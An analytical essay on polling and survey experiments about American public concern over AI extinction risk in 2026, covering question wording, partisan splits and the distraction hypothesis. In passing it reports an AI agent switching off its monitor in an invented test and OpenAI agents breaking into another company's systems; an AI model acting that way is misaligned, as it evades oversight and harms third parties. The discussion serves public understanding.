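Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious. She then hears a warning from a chief executive who, she believes, would be 80 percent likely to give it if the danger were serious and 60 percent likely if it were not. Her estimate should rise only to about 13 percent. If the warning came from somebody who would lose money by giving it, she might put those probabilities at 40 and 10 percent, and her estimate should rise to about 31 percent.

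The figures are invented, but they show that a motive can make a warning less informative without making it evidence of safety. If the executive would give the same warning whether or not the danger was serious, the reader should stay at 10 percent. She should go lower only if she thinks the executive is more likely to give the warning when there is no serious danger than when there is.

The second calculation may also be too generous. Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but sincere people are often wrong, and his sacrifice is not evidence of whether AI systems can escape human control. Tests can address part of that question by showing whether models detect when they are being examined, whether they tamper with their monitors, and whether proposed safeguards stop them.

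Suppose the scientist in the invented Ostrel story owned shares in one of Ostrel's competitors. Readers would have good reason to be warier of her estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction, since it is a personal judgement that nobody can check. But the agent would still have switched off its monitor in 3 of 200 runs, and a laboratory with no stake in either company could repeat the test.

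## Does public worry rise when alarming coverage does?

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. It is much less clear that the month's extinction warnings changed their minds, because worry about AI had already risen during 2025 and early 2026, and the September totals depend heavily on how each pollster worded the question.

### One question, asked since 2023

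The best record comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". It asked this in two polls in April 2023, and later results appear in YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

| Interviews | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
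| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Worry was lower in early 2025 than in 2023, then returned to almost exactly its 2023 level. With about 1,100 people in each poll, a change has to reach five or six points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in the spring of 2025 was only just large enough, and the further two-point rise by April 2026 could be chance.

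These figures don't follow the headlines in any obvious way. The first two polls came shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in some AI development, but before the extinction statement of May 2023. So 46 percent of Americans were already worried before that year's most prominent extinction headlines. Nobody has counted extinction stories through 2024 and 2025, so we don't know whether coverage fell and recovered along with the worry.

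Alarming coverage can also have no effect on public opinion, or too little to outweigh other influences. In June 2025, a month after the headlines about a jobs "bloodbath", 31 percent of American workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48 percent in August 2024.

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure was 44 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2023. The interviews may have taken place before Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic, so the rise among liberals may be unrelated to his warning. These figures are not enough to calculate a national total, which also depends on moderates.

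### The polls that followed the warnings

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, just after the heads of three AI companies had called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk.

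Some headlines reported this estimate of risk as an emotion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) kept the number. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) dropped it and replaced "moderate risk" with "terrified". People can think a danger is real without being terrified of it. When YouGov let people choose as many feelings about AI as they liked that spring, 54 percent chose "cautious" and 47 percent "concerned", but only 23 percent chose "scared".

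About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought that the AI leaders warning of extinction believed their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This worry is broader than a fear of extinction, since it also covers harms such as an AI agent emptying someone's bank account.

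The month's highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. But 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while only 33 percent were more concerned about the agents.

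Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) to 55 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and was 53 percent in late September. Americans had become more pessimistic well before the warnings, and the warnings didn't noticeably increase their pessimism on this question.

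This is plausible because the warnings were about a future catastrophe, and someone who now fears superintelligence may be just as happy as before with the chatbot that corrects her letters. Still, the result counts against the idea that the coverage made people more negative about AI in general.

Opinions on the speed of AI development also look steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view in February, and YouGov found 63 percent in July. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 percent in a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September.

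The match may be partly accidental, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was about 75 percent in Pew's poll and 65 percent in AP-NORC's. These polls show no jump in concern, but the lower AP-NORC figure doesn't establish that concern fell, since people who are pushed to choose may settle for "about right".

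YouGov's own headlines, however, describe rising worry. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes British opinion in the week of a series of warnings. Both findings could reflect an effect of the warnings or the continuation of an existing trend.

### A baseline from before September

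The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania measured opinion twice in the months before the warnings. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers a first wave of interviews from 17 February to 20 March and a second from 16 June to 19 July. Of the 1,330 people in the first wave, 1,241 also took part in the second, so the center could see how those people's answers had changed.

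The share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years was 41.9 percent in the first wave and 39.5 percent in the second. Among those interviewed twice, the average change was a fall of 1.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI also barely changed, from 78 to 76 percent.

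The same survey found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 48.9 to 60.6 percent between the two waves. Since the survey could detect a change that large, general pessimism about AI probably was flat in the first half of 2026.

Annenberg did not ask about extinction in these waves, so they provide no earlier figure to compare with Quinnipiac's 73 percent. They do show that opinion about a local building project can shift by 12 points in four months while opinion about AI's overall effect remains steady.

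### How wording drives the totals

Depending on the question, pollsters in 2026 could report that about a quarter, half or three quarters of Americans took extinction from AI seriously.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
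| Politico, September 2026 | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

"Likely" is the most demanding of these words because respondents must judge a probability. "Concerned" is ambiguous, since one person may mean that extinction has a fair chance of happening and another that it would be terrible even if the chance is small. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's figure of just over 10 percent could answer "not likely", "moderate risk" and "very concerned" in three different polls.

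Quinnipiac's wording makes it even easier to say yes. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will cause* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* survival, which it could do without causing extinction.

Comparing YouGov's 45 percent in April with Quinnipiac's 73 percent in September suggests a rise of 28 points. Part of that difference comes from people with no opinion, who made up 18 percent of YouGov's sample and about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's. Excluding them gives 54 and 74 percent, a gap of 20 points. Some combination of wording, polling method and a real change in opinion must explain the rest, but the two polls don't show how much each contributed.

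Even a survey question that seems to lean one way can mislead when its result is reported alone. In a survey reported in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful outcomes, but 51.7 percent agreed that it would have unintended valuable ones. A pollster who published only one of those results could make the public seem mainly fearful or mainly hopeful.

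Wording does not always matter, though. The best example is a pair of YouGov polls from April 2023, in both of which 46 percent of people said they were concerned about human extinction by AI. In the first, people had just read a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened them into saying they were concerned. In the second, YouGov moved that question to the end, asked first about human extinction from any cause, listed AI alongside eight other threats, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did.

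The question about concern stayed much the same, and it was mostly the surrounding questions that changed. The effects of those changes may also have cancelled out. Dropping the "profound risks" should have lowered concern, but a list that included nuclear weapons and asteroids may have made people gloomier. YouGov noticed a similar effect in its own results. Only 43 percent of respondents were concerned about human extinction in general, while 66 percent were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. People apparently worry more easily about a danger when its cause is named. Concern about AI was not exceptional, ranking fifth among the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

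YouGov's second poll also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57 percent for a plain question, 61 percent when the question cited technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent when it also included critics' reply. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but only about 330 people saw each version, so chance alone could produce a seven-point difference. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but would probably not have detected a small one.

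### Left and right move apart

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried about extinction than liberals. By September 2026 the two groups differed on almost every question about AI's dangers, though the size of the gap varied widely from question to question.

| Poll | Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
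| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | Democrats 71% | Republicans 66% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | Democrats 68% | Republicans 56% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk to humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |
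| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Democrats, about three quarters | Republicans, about half |

The gap on the speed of development grew from five points in YouGov (2026) to 12 in July and about 25 in late September. Part of that increase came before the warnings and before President Trump called fears of extinction a hoax. The last figure comes from a different pollster, so the size of the later increase is uncertain, but one possible explanation for it is that Republicans took their cue from Trump.

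His influence had limits. He published the "hoax" post on 14 September, while Public First was still interviewing, and 60 percent of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk anyway.

This pattern is hard to explain if frightening articles simply frighten their readers. Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones between 2022 and October 2024, yet the worry grew among liberals. Coverage may have changed since, and neither side reads only its own newspapers. Liberals may also have become more worried because a president they distrust is in charge of AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of all adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

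### Thinking it likely, and ranking it low

People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without ranking it among their most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented results from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI that high.

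Only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two political issues. They were a minority of the 6 percent who ranked AI that highly, most of whom presumably had other reasons, such as concerns about work, children or data centers.

Voters who leave AI out of their top two issues may still care about it. They may choose inflation and health care because those problems are hurting them now, or because they see nothing a government could do about AI. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Jain expects opinion to move quickly if that happens, as it did when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Polls had already shown that the decision was unpopular, but once the Court made it, it cost Republicans votes.

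Questions that don't force respondents to choose give a very different impression. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also put that result in its headline. That result and The Argument's 6 percent can both be accurate, because respondents can call several things important.

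Agenda-setting affects how much priority people give an issue, so September's coverage could have raised the 6 percent figure without changing the 27 percent. The most useful follow-up to The Argument's poll would be to ask voters the same two questions again after the warnings.

### Why a rise would not prove that coverage caused it

Even if YouGov had asked its question on both 7 and 21 September, and concern had risen from 45 to 55 percent, that would not show that alarming coverage caused the rise.

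Over the same period, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and the heads of competing companies asked in September to be slowed down. A sensible person might worry more after learning either fact, however calmly a newspaper reported it. Most people heard about these events only through the news, so coverage certainly played a part. We don't yet know whether alarmist wording added to the effect of the facts, and finding out requires a randomised comparison of texts.

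People also learn about AI by using it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more and viewing it more negatively. But in Annenberg's summer wave, heavy users were less negative than non-users: 29 percent of them expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. YouGov found the opposite pattern for extinction in 2023, when 63 percent of frequent users were concerned about it, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI. Early users were an unusual group, and people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so neither comparison shows how using AI affects a person's fears.

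Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' attitudes changed most. Pew Research Center also described growing worry in August. If concern was already rising by a point or two a month, a poll after any news event would show an increase.

There is also no control group, because nobody could keep the September warnings from part of the country. Comparing people who followed the story with people who missed it doesn't solve this, because worried people may seek out such news. Worry may also cause the coverage, if editors run more of it because their audience is already anxious.

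### What better data could show

Interviewing the same people again would help most. Annenberg already has answers from 1,241 Americans who took part twice before September. If it questioned them a third time, and asked how much they had seen about the extinction warnings, researchers could compare changes instead of levels. Imagine that concern rose from 45 to 57 percent among people who saw a lot of coverage, and from 40 to 47 percent among people who saw little. The extra rise would be

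$$(57 - 45) - (47 - 40) = 5 \text{ points}$$

The seven points that both groups share could come from anything that affected everyone. The remaining five would be a reasonable estimate of what heavy exposure added if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can fully check that assumption, but earlier survey waves would show whether the groups had been changing by similar amounts.

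Interviewing the same people repeatedly would also reveal changes that an overall figure hides. The correlation between people's two answers to Annenberg's question about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean the answers lined up perfectly. Many people must have changed their answers, although the average hardly moved. A burst of frightening news might also leave the average about the same if it alarmed some people and convinced others that it is all hype.

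A count of the coverage is also missing. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and that the two YouGov series it follows are updated only twice a year. That is far too seldom to catch the effect of a story that dominates the news for a week or two. Researchers would need to ask the same question every week and, over the same weeks, count articles and broadcasts about AI, weighted by how many people saw them. They would also have to count alarmist and measured reports separately, since a hundred calm stories might raise concern as much as ten frightening ones. If worry consistently rose after alarmist coverage did, and not before, that would be much stronger evidence that the coverage was responsible than any single poll from September.

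## What do experiments show about alarmist and measured wording?

Experiments show that people who read about AI catastrophe think it somewhat more likely, at least for a few minutes afterwards. They show little sign of worrying less about immediate harms as a result. The effect of alarmist wording on its own is unknown, because researchers have compared texts on different subjects or with different information, rather than alarmist and measured reports of the same facts.

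### The case for distraction

Critics have complained for years that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from immediate harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Two columnists argued for it on 14 September 2026, three days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown.

Lennard (2026) wrote in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that warnings of extinction give the industry "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI already does. She found it suspicious that tech executives shifted the discussion to extinction while people of all parties were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She thought asking whether the executives believed their own warnings was a waste of time, because the warnings served their interests either way.

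In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepted that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere. Ball cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who has said that claims about existential threats may act as a smokescreen for real dangers, whether or not anyone intends them to. The real dangers Ball listed included fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright breaches and faked videos that undermine elections.

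Ball also argued that apocalyptic stories shift the blame. Many reports of the July break-in described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had run the test without the usual safeguards and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

Both columns claim that readers stop worrying about fraud when they hear about extinction, and that companies and governments escape pressure to act. Experiments can test the claim about readers fairly easily.

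### A finite pool of worry

The claim about readers depends on an idea that psychologists call the "finite pool of worry". People can only worry so much, so a new fear has to push out an old one. Researchers who study opinion on climate change have used the idea to explain why concern about the climate may fall during a recession. In its strictest form, it says that

$$\text{worry about extinction} + \text{worry about immediate harms} + \text{all other worry} = \text{constant}$$

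If an article raises the first term by one point, the other two must fall by a total of one point. The whole fall could come from the third term, so that the reader worries less about her rent but just as much about biased hiring tools. The distraction hypothesis must therefore also assume that fears about the same technology compete most directly with each other. With that assumption, it predicts that people who have just read about extinction will rate AI's immediate harms lower than people who have read nothing.

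Fear of one AI risk could also increase fear of others instead of reducing it. For example, someone who learns that experts think AI could kill everyone may become less willing to let it choose between job applicants.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the prediction in three survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and none joined more than one experiment. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

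Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

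Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people answering it mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments.

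The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. A positive number means the extinction headlines raised the rating. The 95 percent intervals show the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. They are approximate, calculated from the published effects and P values. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. An asterisk marks an interval that may be narrower than shown because its P value rounds to 0.00. The last column adjusts the P value for the large number of comparisons, since a few would look significant by chance.

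| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48* | 0.00 |
| Existential risks, capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42* | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31* | 0.00 |
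| Immediate risks, capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13* | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

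The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the headlines' seven effects on worry about immediate risks were also positive, although most of those six were small enough to be due to chance. All seven should have been negative if worrying more about one AI danger meant worrying less about the others.

The exception is the second experiment's finding that extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms. This result only just missed the usual threshold for significance after the adjustment, and the distraction hypothesis predicts it. But the same participants rated immediate harms as more likely, and the third experiment found no fall in impact. The two impact results average to a fall of about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale, which chance could easily produce. The experiments also differed in who took part (only the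 second included Britons) and in how many statements each person rated, and either difference might have affected the results.

The paper's title is therefore a little firmer than its results. The text is more careful and reports no "consistent evidence" that extinction narratives systematically distract. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that debating distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The third experiment, the largest, makes a big distraction effect unlikely, because even the lower ends of its intervals allow a fall of only about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

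In the third experiment, even participants who had just read five headlines about catastrophe rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones.

### How large is 0.28?

The biggest effect on the five-point scale was the 0.28-point rise in the first experiment. That difference from the control group's average could come from small changes in many readers or large changes in a few. It would arise if 28 out of every 100 readers moved up one step, for example from 2 to 3, or if seven jumped from 1 to 5, while the rest answered as they would have anyway.

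The scale has four steps from bottom to top, so 0.28 is 7 percent of its length. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, the effect size would be 0.28/1.2, or about 0.23, just above what researchers conventionally call small.

Effects measured on different scales are easy to misread. In the third experiment, the effect on existential risk was 0.25 on the five-point scale and 0.31 on the ten-point scale. The second number is larger, but it is only about 3 percent of its scale's range, compared with 6 percent for the first.

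### Can institutions be distracted when readers are not?

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against distraction among readers, because participants were randomly assigned, the samples were large and most of the effects were in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis predicts. It is hardly evidence about editors, legislators and funders, who may have a finite pool of attention or money even though readers don't seem to have a finite pool of worry. A person can worry about two risks at once, but a committee can't spend the same afternoon on both superintelligence and facial recognition. Similarly, a newspaper has one lead story, and a foundation can give away each dollar only once.

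*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) accuses the industry of using the apocalypse to "misdirect both opposition and regulation", a claim that experiments on readers can only partly test.

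Scarce time and money make institutional distraction possible, but someone still has to show that it happened. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. According to its first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
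3. It helps AI companies turn public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of present AI.

The second premise is that these effects would distract from the harm AI does today. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

Swoboda and his co-authors found the first effect poorly supported. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both that growth and the fear without either causing the other. The extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. On the second effect, they noted that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives.

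Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the team has a stake in the answer. The team's demand for evidence of cause and effect is still fair. Lennard's observation about timing isn't such evidence, because the warnings of September 2026 also followed a resignation and a summer of security incidents.

The available counts suggest that talk of extinction had not crowded out much coverage of other AI harms by late 2024. Allaham and colleagues found extinction in only 7.2 percent of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI, though coverage in September 2026 could have been different. A direct test would check whether newspapers published fewer reports on fraud, bias and surveillance in the weeks when extinction led the news than in the weeks just before and after.

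### What single articles and videos did

The first tests of real news items about AI extinction came from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make the public aware of such risks. Alexia Georgiadis studied 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50, each of which saw one article or video. According to the online *Paper summary* of the study, participants answered two questions before and after:

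- Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years?
- What is the chance, as a percentage, that AI will do so?

Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 percent of participants put AI on their list for the first time or moved it up. The average estimate of the chance rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised it more than articles did.

Those interviews took place in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven media items. This round included a new question that asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose after every item. The smallest increase was 0.7 points, for a Fox News video, and the largest was 1.5 points, for items from CNN and *The Economist*.

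The Observatory's results for *TIME* complicate its suggestion that trusted outlets persuade people more. An article there by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised readers' average estimate of the probability of extinction by 11 percentage points, while one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about four. Yet both raised concern by 1.3 points. Only 50 participants read each article, so the difference in estimates may be partly due to chance, but it illustrates how concern and estimated probability can change by different amounts.

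Before seeing any study material, 6.9 percent of participants in the first round listed AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 12.3 percent in the second. The Observatory reported this as a 178 percent increase, but it is 78 percent. It attributed the rise to the wave of news about ChatGPT. That is plausible, but the first round included Dutch people and the second did not.

Neither round had a control group. People who list causes of extinction right after reading about killer AI may write "AI" because it is fresh in their minds, or because they guess what the researchers hope to see. Hoes and Gilardi reduced both problems by comparing separate groups that each answered after reading.

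The same weakness affects a study of an event at Harvard that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The people who knew least about the subject changed most. The audience became more worried despite hearing two sides, but we can't tell what effect the talk would have had alone, and an audience that starts at 50 percent is not typical of the public.

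### Changing the subject or changing the words

In an early randomised experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave some Americans a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and improve their lives, and gave others a sentence saying that it could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 percent in the first group, 55 percent in the second and 58 percent among people who read neither sentence. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves. The small effect of the wording is unsurprising, since one sentence is much less than a news article.

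*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used whole news articles about robots working beside people in factories. Readers judged the positive articles more favourably than the negative ones, especially in how the articles made them feel. This shows that readers noticed the tone, but not that they changed their minds about robots.

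*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent experiment because it changed the wording while keeping the content the same. It tested anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

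Across both technologies, the results favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the last. The measures included how much responsibility people assigned to the user, the company and the AI system when something went wrong. This is some evidence, though not strong, against Ball's fear that "gone rogue" lets companies escape responsibility, because a calm explanation of how models work is very different from a report about a break-in.

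A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic and other large-scale harms. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on how responsible users and companies are for harm from AI didn't change. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, although that question was much closer to the packet's subject.

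Hou's team measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. The Bayes factor for safety testing was 37, which means the data were about 37 times as likely if reading had changed people's answers as if it had not. For AI's effect on society, it was 147,324. A larger Bayes factor is stronger evidence that answers changed, but it doesn't mean they changed more.

The team concluded that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. That fits their results, but the Doomsday packet differed from the others in subject, information and tone, and the researchers compared its readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. The packet might therefore have worked just as well or much less well in measured language.

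### Does fear make people look away?

Health campaigners have studied frightening messages for decades. They call a message that tries to change behaviour by scaring people a fear appeal. In the 1990s the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed an influential account of how such messages work, the extended parallel process model. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) summarises it roughly as follows:

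| How serious does the threat seem? | Does a workable response seem available? | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Not serious | Either | The reader ignores the message |
| Serious | Yes | The reader follows the advice |
| Serious | No | The reader rejects the advice, or does the opposite |

In the last case, people try to reduce their fear instead of the danger. A smoker who thinks quitting is hopeless may throw the leaflet away. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) notes that tests have not clearly confirmed the model, though researchers agree that both the threat and people's belief that they can cope affect persuasion. *Investigation of the Effect of Fear and Stress on Password Choice* (2020) cites research in which information about how to cope matters more than warnings do.

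Extinction stories often resemble the bottom row. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, continues with the question of how to respond, "What are we supposed to do about it?" Coxon wanted companies and governments to slow down together, but that is a step for presidents and chief executives to take. An ordinary reader may feel that she can do nothing, and according to the model, she will then stop reading or decide that it is all science fiction.

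The closest test with AI is a master's dissertation at Oxford, which its author describes in an undated online post. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The "fear" article covered only the risks, the "hope" article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the "mixed" article moved from fear to hope.

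The fear article raised people's rating of the risk most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of those who read the fear article called existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect.

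Support for policy followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hope article had the largest effect, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. An automated summary posted under the study nevertheless included the claim that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support". The fear article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in AI development.

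The model's prediction of avoidance did not come true. Readers of the fear article, like readers of the hope article, were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI's risks and talk about them, though people may not do what they say they will. People who thought regulation would work were also more likely to support it, which fits Witte's model, but they may have thought it would work because they already liked the idea.

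Johanna tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to treat the results with caution. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, so anything peculiar to an article could have affected the answers. The hope article both added possible solutions and spent less time on the threat, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated. A proper test of the model would use four articles, with a strong or weak threat and with or without something readers could do about it.

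Some campaigners believe that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising people because it provokes fear of death. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people defend themselves against reminders of mortality, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience they can relate to a takeover by machines. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

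Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The ranking can help a campaign choose a slogan, but it can't show that extinction messages put people off, because one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. It also can't show that extinction ranked last because people fear death. They may think extinction is unlikely, or that a petition wouldn't prevent it.

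### What the experiments leave out

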